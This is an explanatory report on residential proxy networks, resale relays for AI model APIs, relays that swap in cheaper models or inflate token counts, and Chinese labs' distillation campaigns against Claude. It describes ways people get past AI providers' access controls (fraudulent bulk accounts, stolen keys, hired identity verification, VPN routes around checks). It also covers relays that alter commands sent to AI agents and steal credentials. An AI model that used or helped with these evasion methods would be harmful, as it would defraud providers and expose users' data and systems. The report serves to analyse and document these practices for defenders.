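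Synthient's study is recent enough to include that demand, but it covers only providers the company considers high-risk. In May 2026 it saw those providers' customers contact about 9.2 million domains and subdomains. Most of the activity went to valuable targets such as Ticketmaster, Google and Walmart. Synthient thinks much of the traffic to video and media sites is a mix of scraping, bots and credential stuffing, in which criminals try stolen passwords on other websites. People who take over streaming accounts this way can resell the subscriptions.

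Synthient argues that proxy companies exaggerate the role of AI to improve their image, a practice it calls "AI washing", and that most of the traffic it observes supports abuse. It attributes 9.3% of Popa's traffic to advertising and considers most of that fraudulent. But the much larger video and media category could include both criminals testing passwords and companies collecting video to train AI models, so the published categories don't show how much of the traffic is abuse.

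A few big customers can also change the mix of traffic. In February 2026 data on one of IPIDEA's SDKs, the leading uses were advertising fraud, attacks on other devices in the same homes as the exit nodes, and credential stuffing against Comcast email accounts. Synthient thinks this shows how much a single high-paying client can influence the traffic. If so, one month of data from one network is a poor guide to the whole market.

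hCaptcha used logs from independent researchers and data on recent attacks against its own customers. It attributes 20% to 50% of all requests on many services to advertising fraud, and describes a large proportion of requests on most services as going to Google Search, probably to generate fake clicks that push certain sites up the rankings.

The estimate of 30% to 95% combines "blackhat" activity, which is malicious, with "greyhat" activity, which usually means activity that may break a website's rules without being clearly criminal. Scraping for AI could count as greyhat or legitimate, depending on the site and who is judging. hCaptcha acknowledges that classifying some of the activity would require checking the policies of every site involved, which it did not do.

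The report's summary says that the majority of the traffic appears malicious, but the lower end of the range is well below half. Including attacks on hCaptcha's customers also biases the sample towards abuse. hCaptcha profits from concern about such attacks. The company says it can't confirm the estimate without the proxy services' internal data, and that individual services probably know their own proportion well.

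### Hundreds of threat groups

Google's counts of hackers and spies are the best evidence that serious attackers use these networks. According to Help Net Security, Google saw more than 550 threat groups on IPIDEA's exit nodes in one week of January 2026, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. In one week of June, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw 316 "distinct threat clusters" on suspected NetNut exit nodes. The attackers used household IP addresses to get into victims' systems, reach their own servers, and try a few common passwords on many accounts, which is known as password spraying.

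Neither count gives a share of the traffic. A group that logs in to one stolen mailbox counts as much as a group that attacks thousands of companies, and Google doesn't say how many other customers the networks had.

The number of clusters, 316, is little guide to how much traffic they generated, as a hypothetical example shows. NetNut had at least two million devices. If each carried 50 megabytes a day, the average that Bright Data gives for its own network, NetNut would move 700 terabytes in a week. The 316 clusters would account for less than half a percent of that if each used ten gigabytes that week, and 45% if each used a terabyte.

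The two counts also don't show that NetNut attracted fewer attackers than IPIDEA, because they come from different months and Google counted "groups" in one and "clusters" in the other. Some attackers may appear in both counts, because proxy companies resell each other's devices.

### Lawful uses and customer checks

Residential proxies have many lawful uses. Help Net Security lists market research, price comparison, app testing, fraud verification and security research. hCaptcha, a strong critic of the industry, accepts that a company may need addresses in several regions to check whether its advertisements appear there. Academic researchers are customers too. Mi and colleagues spent $2,800 on the services they studied.

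Some proxy companies say they keep criminals out by checking their customers, and Bright Data says its SDK contacts only approved domains. Huang and colleagues found some evidence that such controls work. Honeygain turned the team down as a customer because of its strict background checks, while PacketStream and IPRoyal accepted them. The team's PacketStream and IPRoyal exit nodes carried outgoing spam, but its Honeygain nodes carried none, even though they handled more than twice as much data as the IPRoyal nodes. The checks may explain this, or Honeygain may have blocked outgoing email. After the team reported its findings, IPRoyal began working with them to trace the abuse.

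Reselling weakens these checks. In 2017 Mi and colleagues found that IAPS Security was very likely reselling Luminati's network. Luminati checked its customers' backgrounds, but IAPS did not, and it accepted bitcoin. A customer Luminati would have rejected could therefore have reached the same devices through IAPS. hCaptcha says that criminals can buy identities cheaply, and that resellers have little incentive to look closely at a new start-up with a ".ai" web address.

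Proxy services with weak customer checks remain easy to find. In *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*, Santos selected 30 services known for weak checks from a list of more than 150. Many services ask for no customer information and accept cryptocurrency. A proxy company's claims about its customers may therefore be true of those it deals with directly but not of everyone who uses its devices.

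### Is AI driving the market?

The proxy companies Bright Data and Oxylabs advertise their networks for scraping AI training data, and Synthient finds that many of the largest providers have changed their branding to emphasise AI. IPIDEA did the same before Google acted against it. This marketing shows which customers the companies hope to attract, but not where most of their revenue comes from.

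Sundvall and Brunsdon, researchers at Infoblox, have some evidence that use of residential proxies is growing. Before a device contacts a server by name, it has to look up the server's IP address, and Infoblox handles these lookups for its business customers. Lookups of domains belonging to residential proxy services rose from nearly 400 billion a month in January 2025 to over 500 billion in April 2026. Sundvall and Brunsdon call AI training "a major driver" of demand. Bright Data's domains appeared in the lookups of more than half of Infoblox's customers, a larger share than any other service's.

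These figures count devices on company networks that contact proxy services, so they come from the supply side. They would also rise if Infoblox gained customers or if proxy software started contacting those services more often. Sundvall and Brunsdon don't break the growth down by what proxy customers were doing, so their view that AI is a major driver is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

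Synthient complains about AI washing but accepts that AI brings significant revenue into the business, and its founder, Ben Brundage, told iTnews that AI "definitely seems to be driving demand". These positions are compatible because a new group of customers can cause most of the growth and still be a minority. For example, if traffic rose by 25% and AI companies caused all of the increase, they would account for only a fifth of the new total, plus whatever they were already using.

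Prices are another clue, but an ambiguous one. In 2017, one of the services that Mi and colleagues studied raised its price from $3 to $25 per gigabyte within six months. Huang and colleagues paid much less a few years later. PacketStream charged them $1 per gigabyte, and IPRoyal charged $0.80 in February 2023 but $7 by that July. Santos gives a typical price of around $3 in 2026.

More demand from AI companies would normally push prices up. If use has grown while prices have fallen since 2017, the supply of home connections has probably grown faster than demand. Brundage attributes the falling prices largely to networks that rely on botnets, which don't have to pay device owners. Santos's data fit this explanation. In 55 days he recorded 53 million exit-node addresses across the 30 services, and 15% of the addresses also showed an active malware infection. He regards that share as a minimum,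 although services with weak customer checks may also be less careful about where they get their devices.

Lower proxy prices also make scraping worthwhile for more people. Copying the text of the shop's million pages would have cost $1,500 at the 2017 price of $15 per gigabyte, but costs $300 at $3 per gigabyte. Some of the growth in AI scraping may therefore be a result of cheap proxies, as well as a cause of the proxy industry's expansion.

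### Who does the scraping?

An AI developer can use data collected through residential proxies without dealing with a proxy company. It can buy a finished dataset or pay a scraping service that chooses which IP addresses to use.

Olostep, a US company, sells web scraping to AI companies for $9 to $399 a month, depending on the number of requests. It also offers app makers a bandwidth-sharing SDK called Mellowtel. An AI company that buys requests from Olostep doesn't have to recruit households or choose exit nodes. iTnews reports that users of apps with the SDK often aren't told clearly what their connection is used for.

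Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, told iTnews that it does not use Olostep or Mellowtel, but that doesn't rule out other suppliers. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) lists Perplexity, Nvidia, Adobe and Uber among the customers of SerpApi, which runs automated Google searches and sells the results. The list doesn't show whether a company uses the results to train a model, answer users' questions, or do something unrelated to AI, such as check its own search ranking.

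AI companies want web pages for more than training. A chatbot that searches the web needs fresh pages whenever a user asks about something recent, so its developer needs continuing access to websites rather than one large copy. An estimate that counted only training data would miss this traffic.

The exit node's address doesn't identify the scraping service or its customer. So to attribute scraping to an AI developer, an investigator would need contracts, invoices or customer records from the firms in between.

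### Three disputes over scraping

Companies on both sides have argued about these practices in public and in court, but residential proxies are rarely the central issue.

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused Perplexity of using undeclared bots to scrape sites that had blocked it. Cloudflare said the bots posed as an ordinary browser and switched between addresses on different networks, but it did not identify those addresses as household connections. Perplexity denied the accusation and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's. Cloudflare made the accusation in a blog post, not a lawsuit, so no court has tested either account.

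Reddit sued Perplexity and three data companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in a federal court in New York in October 2025. It alleged that the data companies had got past Google's defences to copy Reddit posts from search results, and that Perplexity had bought data from at least one of them. Perplexity, SerpApi and Oxylabs rejected the claims, and Oxylabs argued that no company should claim ownership of public data that doesn't belong to it. Of the three disputes, this one is the most closely connected to residential proxies, because Reddit alleged that the scrapers hid their locations and posed as ordinary people, and Oxylabs sells household IP addresses that customers can use to do that.

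Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Novaknown describes SerpApi's searches as "disguised as ordinary users". A scraper can disguise itself either by faking its browser details or by using a household's IP address, so the description alone doesn't establish that SerpApi used residential proxies.

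Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi on 20 July 2026. Most of the material in Google's search results belongs to other people, and Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system operated with those copyright owners' authority. On that reasoning, the kind of IP address SerpApi used made no difference. The judge permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary search results but let Google amend the rest. Google filed an amended complaint in August that added content licensing terms, according to *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* (Southern, 2026).

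The judge dismissed Google's amended complaint too, on 9 November. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, reports that Google got 21 days, until 30 November, to amend it again. If websites can't use this law against scrapers, they will have to rely more on technical blocking, which is why household addresses are useful to scrapers.

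## How do people barred from an AI model reach it through intermediaries?

Opening an account with an AI provider takes more than a household IP address. Anthropic requires a new customer to have a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address, according to Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who described the trade in AI access for the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also asked some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. People who can't or won't provide these can buy access from a relay, which already has accounts.

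Location is the best-documented reason people are barred from a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Real Money, Fake Models* that customers in China, Russia and Iran can't reach OpenAI's API directly. Anthropic doesn't serve China, and since September 2025 it has refused companies that are more than half owned by firms based there, wherever they operate. Chainalysis (2026), in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models*, describes this exclusion as a US government ban, but Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, attribute it to the AI companies, which fits Qian's account of Anthropic's rules.

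Some people in China can reach Claude just by using a foreign IP address. Qian mentions using it from the mainland through a VPN that exits in Singapore, without triggering the identity check.

Price is another reason to use an intermediary, since a student or a small laboratory may be unable to afford commercial rates. Zhang and colleagues looked at code published with papers from two 2024 AI conferences and found 92 projects that called a language model through an API. Of these, 21 used at least one "shadow API", the team's name for a relay that gets around regional restrictions and whose operator doesn't disclose how it reaches the models. The team then traced those relays' web addresses through other public code and found 17 such services and 187 papers that had used them. Many of this trade's customers are therefore ordinary researchers and programmers.

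Relays also offer some anonymity. Okta, a company that makes login software, found that many sellers ask for no personal information. After a provider closes someone's account, that person can return through a relay without opening another in their own name. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, reports that relays also power services such as "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. It is unclear how many customers turn to relays after a ban, and most of the published evidence concerns people in China and people looking for a discount.

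### What happens to a prompt

AI companies bill API customers by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. A relay keeps its own accounts of who has used how many. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, describes the usual arrangement, which works roughly like this:

1. The customer pays the relay and receives a key, a password-like string that the relay itself has issued. The key means nothing to the AI provider.
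2. The customer points their own software at the relay's server instead of the provider's.
3. The relay's gateway checks the key, picks an account from its pool and forwards the request with that account's credentials. (This gateway chooses accounts, whereas a residential proxy's gateway chooses exit nodes.)
4. The provider answers, and charges the pooled account if there is anything to charge.
5. The gateway passes the answer back and reduces the customer's balance by the usage times a "multiplier" that the relay sets.

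If the provider closes one of the accounts, the gateway moves to the next. The customer may never notice.

Different businesses often handle different parts of reselling access. Merchants sell virtual payment cards and accounts registered in bulk. Account pools combine dozens or hundreds of accounts into a single connection, and relays sell that connection to the public, with invoices and support groups on WeChat. Smaller resellers buy from the relays. Lenhard finds many operators run both a pool and a relay, while Qian says almost nobody runs the whole chain.

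Some relays reach Claude through accounts on Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, which also sell access to the model, instead of connecting to the company that made it. Okta examined a service called Ecomagent, whose website showed a sample answer with an identifier typical of Google's platform. But when Okta tested the service, the answers no longer had that identifier, so the route may have changed.

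The software is free and mostly legitimate. Companies use the same kind of gateway to share their own accounts among staff and track spending, and Cimpanu notes that caching repeated queries can also cut their costs. Lenhard found one of two programs, one-api or new-api, on almost every relay he examined, and Zhang and colleagues found them behind 11 of their 17 services. A large scan by the security firm Team Cymru, described below, mostly found a different program, sub2api. Each group found its relays differently, so these results don't establish which program is most common.

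The latest version of sub2api can turn flat-rate subscriptions into API access, bill each user separately and audit prompts. An operator could use the audit tool to block requests that might get an account banned, or to read what customers write.

### Where the accounts come from

A relay that bought all its tokens at the official price and resold them at a tenth of that price would lose money on every request. Published reports describe several ways to get tokens for less.

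The simplest method for intermediaries is to use free credit. Qian reports that merchants register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 that Anthropic gives new API users. Cloud companies give more. Okta describes a service called Poison Claude, which says on its website that it pools accounts holding bonus credit, such as the $100 Amazon offers, and charges customers 5% to 15% of the official price per token. At those rates, $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15, so the service profits only if it obtains each account for less than that. Ecomagent says it uses credit meant for start-ups, which can be worth up to $350,000 from Google and between $25,000 and $100,000 from Anthropic.

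Subscriptions are another source of access for relays. Anthropic's $200-a-month Max plan includes an allowance that would cost much more through the API. Suppose the allowance was worth $2,000 at API prices (a figure chosen only for illustration). An operator who split it among several customers and charged them 15% of the API price would take in $300 and make $100 after paying for the plan. Relays also resell unused allowances and discounts meant for companies or universities.

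Other accounts come from products built on the models. Lenhard found forum members discussing "reverse-engineered" access to programming tools such as Kiro and Antigravity. Resellers can also sell answers from a shop's customer-service chatbot if its owner hasn't restricted what it will discuss.

Fraud and theft bring an operator's cost of access close to zero. Some operators open accounts with stolen cards, and others pay normally, use the service and then ask the card company to reverse the charge. In "LLMjacking", criminals steal access to someone else's AI account and leave the victim with the bill. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, says that criminals resell such access through relays. API keys are well suited to theft and resale because a key may work for anyone who copies it and often has no expiry date.

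Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the supply is stolen, and Qian says the share is difficult to verify. Team Cymru says the merchants it studied exploit promotional offers and "possibly" steal credentials. Okta found a seller who charged $40 in cryptocurrency for a newly created account with an AI video service. The seller said the account would last longer than a hacked one and falsely promised that its free trial would turn into a paid membership.

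Identity checks make accounts more expensive, but some sellers can still supply verified accounts. Qian describes agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete the checks in person. The precedent is Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises to prove they were human. Merchants in Cambodia and Kenya sold verified scans for under $30.

### What a dollar of tokens costs

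Published prices vary widely.

| Source | Price compared with the official one | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Qian | Usually 10% to 30% | Public discussions among developers, and informal conversations |
| Okta | 10% to 30% in general, 5% to 15% at Poison Claude | Advertisements for more than half a dozen services |
| Lenhard | 2% to 6% at the ten cheapest relays | His own tracking of 49 relays |

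According to Qian, the usual Chinese price for a dollar's worth of tokens is one yuan, or about 14 cents.

Lenhard's cheapest example is a package that cost 425 yuan and came with $3,333 of Anthropic credit, which is 0.13 yuan, or about two US cents, per dollar of credit. He mistakenly presents this as $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent, which would make it far more expensive than buying from Anthropic. Apart from his own tracking, he relies heavily on one Chinese forum, where a commenter claims without evidence that distillation is a "multi-billion" yuan industry.

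These are all advertised prices, which match the real cost only if the relay's operator supplies the named model and counts tokens honestly. Audits have found problems with both.

Not all relays offer discounts. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, studied 20 relays that had English websites and took credit cards or PayPal. Ten charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same, and one charged more. Because the team selected roughly equal numbers of cheap and full-price relays, the split doesn't show how common discounts are across the market, but it does show that some customers pay for convenience rather than a lower price.

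The trade is fairly open. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman describe resellers advertising on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and taking yuan through WeChat or Alipay. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants were selling access to Claude, according to an occupant interviewed for The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, surveyed 100 relays and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. It also saw payments from wallets with suspected links to China rise in the days after US companies released new models. The rise could come from distillers or from programmers who want to try the latest version, but Chainalysis says its data can't confirm the cause.

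Individual relays can be small. Both Poison Claude and Ecomagent accidentally exposed their user counts to Okta, and each had fewer than 1,000.

### Team Cymru's count

The largest survey of relays is Team Cymru's, from September 2026. *80,000 relay servers help users in China…* (Markovic, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. The researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of internet scanning data. Of these, 9,456 ran sub2api and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. The total later passed 80,000, though some of the increase may come from further searching rather than new relays.

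The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. If an AI provider blocked the most popular host, it would still miss almost nine in ten relays and would lose any honest customers who rented servers there.

The count is of servers, not businesses. One seller may run many servers, and some servers may have no paying customers. Qian reports that some Chinese developers have set up their own relays because they don't trust the commercial ones with their data.

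Team Cymru also saw more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to one cluster of 304 relays, hosted by a few companies that rent out virtual servers in the United States. Over eight days in late August, users at those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than seven. This is strong evidence that people in China use relays heavily, because text takes up so little space. The uploads averaged 3.5 gigabytes per address, which is equivalent to billions of characters, although some of the data may have been images or other files, and several people may share an address.

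Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and receiving about 1.4. Team Cymru considers the volume consistent with large-scale automated querying. Its researchers couldn't read the prompts or answers, so they couldn't tell whether the customers were using Claude's outputs to train another model, a practice called distillation.

An AI programming assistant could easily produce the same ratio. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the assistant typically resends the whole conversation at each step. Suppose each step adds four kilobytes to the conversation, one of which is the model's answer. After 28 steps, the assistant has uploaded 1,624 kilobytes and received 28, which is also 58 to one. A distiller who asked short questions and collected long answers would receive more than they sent, but one who recorded Claude doing programming work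 would have much the same ratio as a programmer, so traffic volumes can't distinguish that distiller from a programmer.

It is also unclear where most of the data went. Even if all 17 relays belonged to the cluster, the 81 gigabytes they sent to Anthropic are less than 1% of the 14 terabytes that users uploaded to it. The rest may have gone to other AI companies, to cloud platforms that offer Claude or to account pools that someone else runs. Alternatively, Team Cymru may have seen only some of the onward connections.

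### Where residential proxies fit in

Customers have little reason to hide behind a household address when they connect to a relay, because its operator wants their business. The relay can run on a cheap rented server. Residential proxies are more useful when the operator opens and uses accounts with the AI provider.

Relays don't always need residential proxies to reach an AI company. The 17 relays that Team Cymru saw sending traffic straight to Anthropic connected from their own servers, so that traffic didn't pass through anyone's home. Data-centre addresses are normal for API traffic but less so for a personal subscription.

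The best clue to how common residential proxies are in this trade comes from the sponsors of sub2api. The project's GitHub page lists 26 of them:

- 15 sell access to AI models through relays
- seven sell residential proxies
- two sell accounts with AI services
- one runs a delivery network built for relay traffic
- one resells image and video generation.

Seven proxy companies paid to advertise to people who run relays, most likely because relay operators buy household addresses or because the companies hope they will. The sponsor list can't show how many operators buy these addresses or what they use them for, and some advertising fails. The seven companies make up 27% of the 26 sponsors, but this doesn't mean that 27% of relays use residential proxies. Sponsorship also doesn't make the companies "illicit", as Cimpanu calls them, since both the software and residential proxies have lawful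 uses.

Okta's sign-up data show that bulk registration doesn't always require many IP addresses. Between June 2023 and July 2026, an AI video company that offered free trials received more than 105,000 automated attempts to register from 251 addresses, or over 400 per address. A customer of a big residential proxy network could have used a fresh address for each attempt. Okta linked the fraudulent registrations to proxy providers and VPNs but didn't say how many of the addresses were residential. Stricter checks might force fraudsters to spread their attempts across more addresses.

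Anthropic's report that operators affiliated with Alibaba used residential proxies with nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts is still the clearest direct evidence that someone has combined the two. The report concerns one large customer, and the many small relays that sell to programmers may work differently.

### Paying for one model and getting another

A relay's customer sees only an answer and the name of a model, and the relay controls both. The relay can send the request to a cheaper model and keep the difference in price. Chinese users describe the result with a word that Qian translates as "dumbed-down".

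Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services they had found. Each offered eight models, for a total of 24 combinations. The team sent each one a set of questions designed to bring out a model's characteristic style, then compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised. On two services, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. In tests on known models, 96% of the method's results were correct.

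Not all 11 mismatches look like cheating, though. In four, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. These substitutions wouldn't obviously save the operator money. They might be errors in the test, or the operator might have sent the request to whatever model was available.

In the study's most quoted result, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions from a US medical licensing test through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the three relays. Qian cites this as evidence of model swapping, but the identification test matched all three relays' answers to Gemini-2.5-flash, although one was further from the official version than the team's threshold allowed. The relays may have changed the model's settings or instructions, or the test may have missed a substitution. Customers got much worse answers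 either way, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't show that the relays had replaced the model. The researchers identified 17 relays and tested three, though Qian writes that they audited 17.

Two later studies tested relays with factual questions instead. *KBF* (2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, because models tend to differ in which of these they answer correctly. It flagged 7 of 28 model connections on six platforms, and most of the flagged connections were for expensive models.

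Wu and colleagues built on this method in the most recent audit, which covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it could usually answer and cheaper models often couldn't. They asked each question five times and compared the relays' results with those of the official APIs. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave noticeably different results for at least one model, and so did two of the other ten. A gap this large would appear about 7% of the time if price made no difference, so the evidence that cheap relays give worse answers is only suggestive. The worst relay got 41% of the Opus answers right, compared with 100% for the official API.

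The team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Six relays failed both times, while others improved or got worse. One relay that charged the official price passed the first time, but in the second round some of its answers said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet and the 2026 Super Bowl hadn't been played. On other attempts it answered the same questions correctly. The relay may have begun sending part of its traffic to an older model. A customer who checks a relay only once, before subscribing, could easily miss such a change.

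Even repeated checks can miss a relay that swaps models for some of its answers. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, and their test detected the swap only 4% of the time. When they replaced half, it detected the swap 78% of the time. A relay may also fail the test only because it added instructions of its own.

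Some relays also report more tokens than the customer sent. For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays counted more than 4,400. Five relays reported at least 4,200 extra tokens on identical requests, and in one case about 60,000. Either hidden instructions added to every prompt or false accounting could explain this. Wu and colleagues could compare charges with account balances at only one of the five, and that relay billed for the extra tokens. A fixed surcharge of 4,200 tokens adds about 4% to a 100,000-token programming request but makes up nearly all the input on a short question. However, many of the extra tokens were in a category that providers usually charge at a lower rate.

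A substituted model can also distort research results. Zhang and colleagues tried to trick models into answering harmful requests and scored how harmful the answers were. With one method, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through the official API but 0.67 to 0.68 through the relays. A safety researcher using one of those relays would have concluded that the model resisted the attack better than it really did.

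### What the operator can read, keep and change

Some relay operators save their customers' conversations and sell them. Conversations with a programming assistant are especially valuable because they contain private code, a series of attempted solutions and often the user's opinion on whether the answer worked. Another AI developer could use them to train models.

The size of the trade in relay logs is uncertain. Several Chinese developers told Qian that relays make their real profit by selling logs and offer cheap tokens mainly to attract customers. Datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin are freely available online. But Qian says that nobody has verified whether operators collect and sell logs systematically, and the low prices aren't proof, because stolen cards and free credit could also explain them. Audits can't help much because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a relay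 can give perfect answers while storing every conversation.

In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about the risks of privacy breaches and illicit data trading when using relays for foreign models (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). Customers have little recourse if something goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and that four of the 17 had shut down by the time the paper came out.

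A relay can also alter the model's answer before passing it on. This is most dangerous with AI agents, which may run a command from the model without a person reading it first. *What We Found in 428 AI Relay Services*, by Black & White Path, summarises a study in which researchers from the University of California, Santa Barbara, bought access to 28 relays and collected 400 free ones. They connected an agent to each relay and gave it fake passwords and keys to handle. Nine relays changed the commands sent to the agent, 17 took fake keys for Amazon's cloud, and one stole cryptocurrency.

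Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from their 20 relays. This is compatible with 9 in 428 relays tampering with commands, because at that rate a random group of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also used simple requests with no secrets to steal and never ran the commands they received, so their tests could have missed relays that tamper only when the target is worthwhile. They did find four relays that returned requests to use a tool after the researchers had switched tools off. They advise having the customer's own software check every such request before running it, because the relay can't be relied on to pass the restriction along.

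## What have AI companies and governments found behind this access?

Many of a relay's customers are programmers and students looking for a discount. Anthropic and the US government say others are Chinese AI companies that used fraudulent accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers and trained their own models on them. Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, is normal when a company uses its own models, but illicit when it covertly uses another company's model against the provider's terms. Anthropic published the most detailed evidence, in February and September 2026, and mentioned residential proxies in only one of the campaigns it described.

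### Three labs in February

In its February report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The three campaigns concentrated on Claude's main strengths, which Anthropic lists as programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used the alternatives to train its own models to steer away from such topics.

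Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of that version's release.

The same report describes the network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic doesn't say which lab used the network, so these accounts may not make up most of the 24,000. The network also mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so some of its accounts may have had nothing to do with the three companies.

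### Seven labs in September

The September report covers seven Chinese companies, including the three from February. Zhipu is better known abroad as Z.ai.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Route to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Over 151 million | Residential proxies, at least for the first pool |
| Moonshot | May to July | 5,380 during one ten-day period | Over 23 million | A "proxy service network" |
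| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | No figure | Over 12.1 million | Some accounts that Alibaba also used |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 273 during one ten-day period | Over 3.4 million | Rotation through the accounts |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 | "Proxy services", and some accounts that Alibaba also used |
| SenseTime | No figure | No figure | No figure | Bought records of other people's exchanges |
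| MiniMax | No figure | No figure | No figure | Its own relay, behind a shell company |

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for roughly four-fifths of them. The totals are a poor way to rank the others because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000.

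In two weeks of July, Anthropic counted about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek as it had reported in February. DeepSeek may have expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have got better at recognising it.

The number of exchanges also overstates how much new training material the companies collected. Most of Zhipu's three million exchanges in ten days of June were for cleaning up answers it already had. Alibaba used Claude both to collect answers and to help build its own training systems. Programming assistants inflate the count too, because one task can take dozens of exchanges.

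### Alibaba and the household connections

Anthropic calls Alibaba's campaign the largest distillation attack it has measured. The operators collected written-out reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it to help train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 to 3.7 models. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

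The first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used residential proxies. When Anthropic banned it, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic doesn't say how large the second pool was or whether it also used residential proxies. If the accounts that also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi were in the first pool, those requests may have passed through home internet connections too.

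Household addresses didn't keep the first pool of accounts from being banned, but the ban doesn't show how long the addresses delayed detection, or whether Anthropic found the accounts through their payments, their prompts or something else.

A campaign this large would need only a small part of a residential proxy network. If each of the 5,000 accounts had its own household address, they would use 0.25% of the two million devices that Google attributed to NetNut. The bandwidth would also be affordable. As an illustration, if all 151 million exchanges went through homes and each moved 100 kilobytes, the total would be about 15,100 gigabytes, which would cost between $7,400 and $74,000 at the prices Rijo collected.

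Anthropic had given quite different figures in a June letter to US senators. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The September report doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures.

Growth could explain the difference in exchanges only if the June count stopped well before the letter became public on 24 June and the campaign ran close to its peak for most of the remaining time. At least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must have fallen outside the June count. At the peak rate of three million a day, they would take about 41 days, but only 37 days of June and July remained after 24 June. Anthropic may instead have gone back and linked more traffic to Alibaba. The 25,000 accounts could include the second pool and accounts that Anthropic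 had already banned.

### Asking Kimi and getting Claude

Relays sometimes pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, but Anthropic accuses Moonshot of sometimes passing off the more expensive Claude as its own model, Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through the 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

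Each of those accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day, which a person using a chatbot could easily exceed. At Alibaba's peak, the average was in the hundreds. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of a campaign's size, because one operator may send many requests through a few accounts while another spreads them across many.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who reached its models through outside programming tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models but replayed their conversations through Claude to produce training data. Most of the replaying began near the end of a free trial of one of Xiaomi's models, and Anthropic suspects Xiaomi offered the trial partly to gather conversations.

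As a result, Anthropic received confidential material from people who had never chosen to use Claude. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded records of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that their requests would go to another company.

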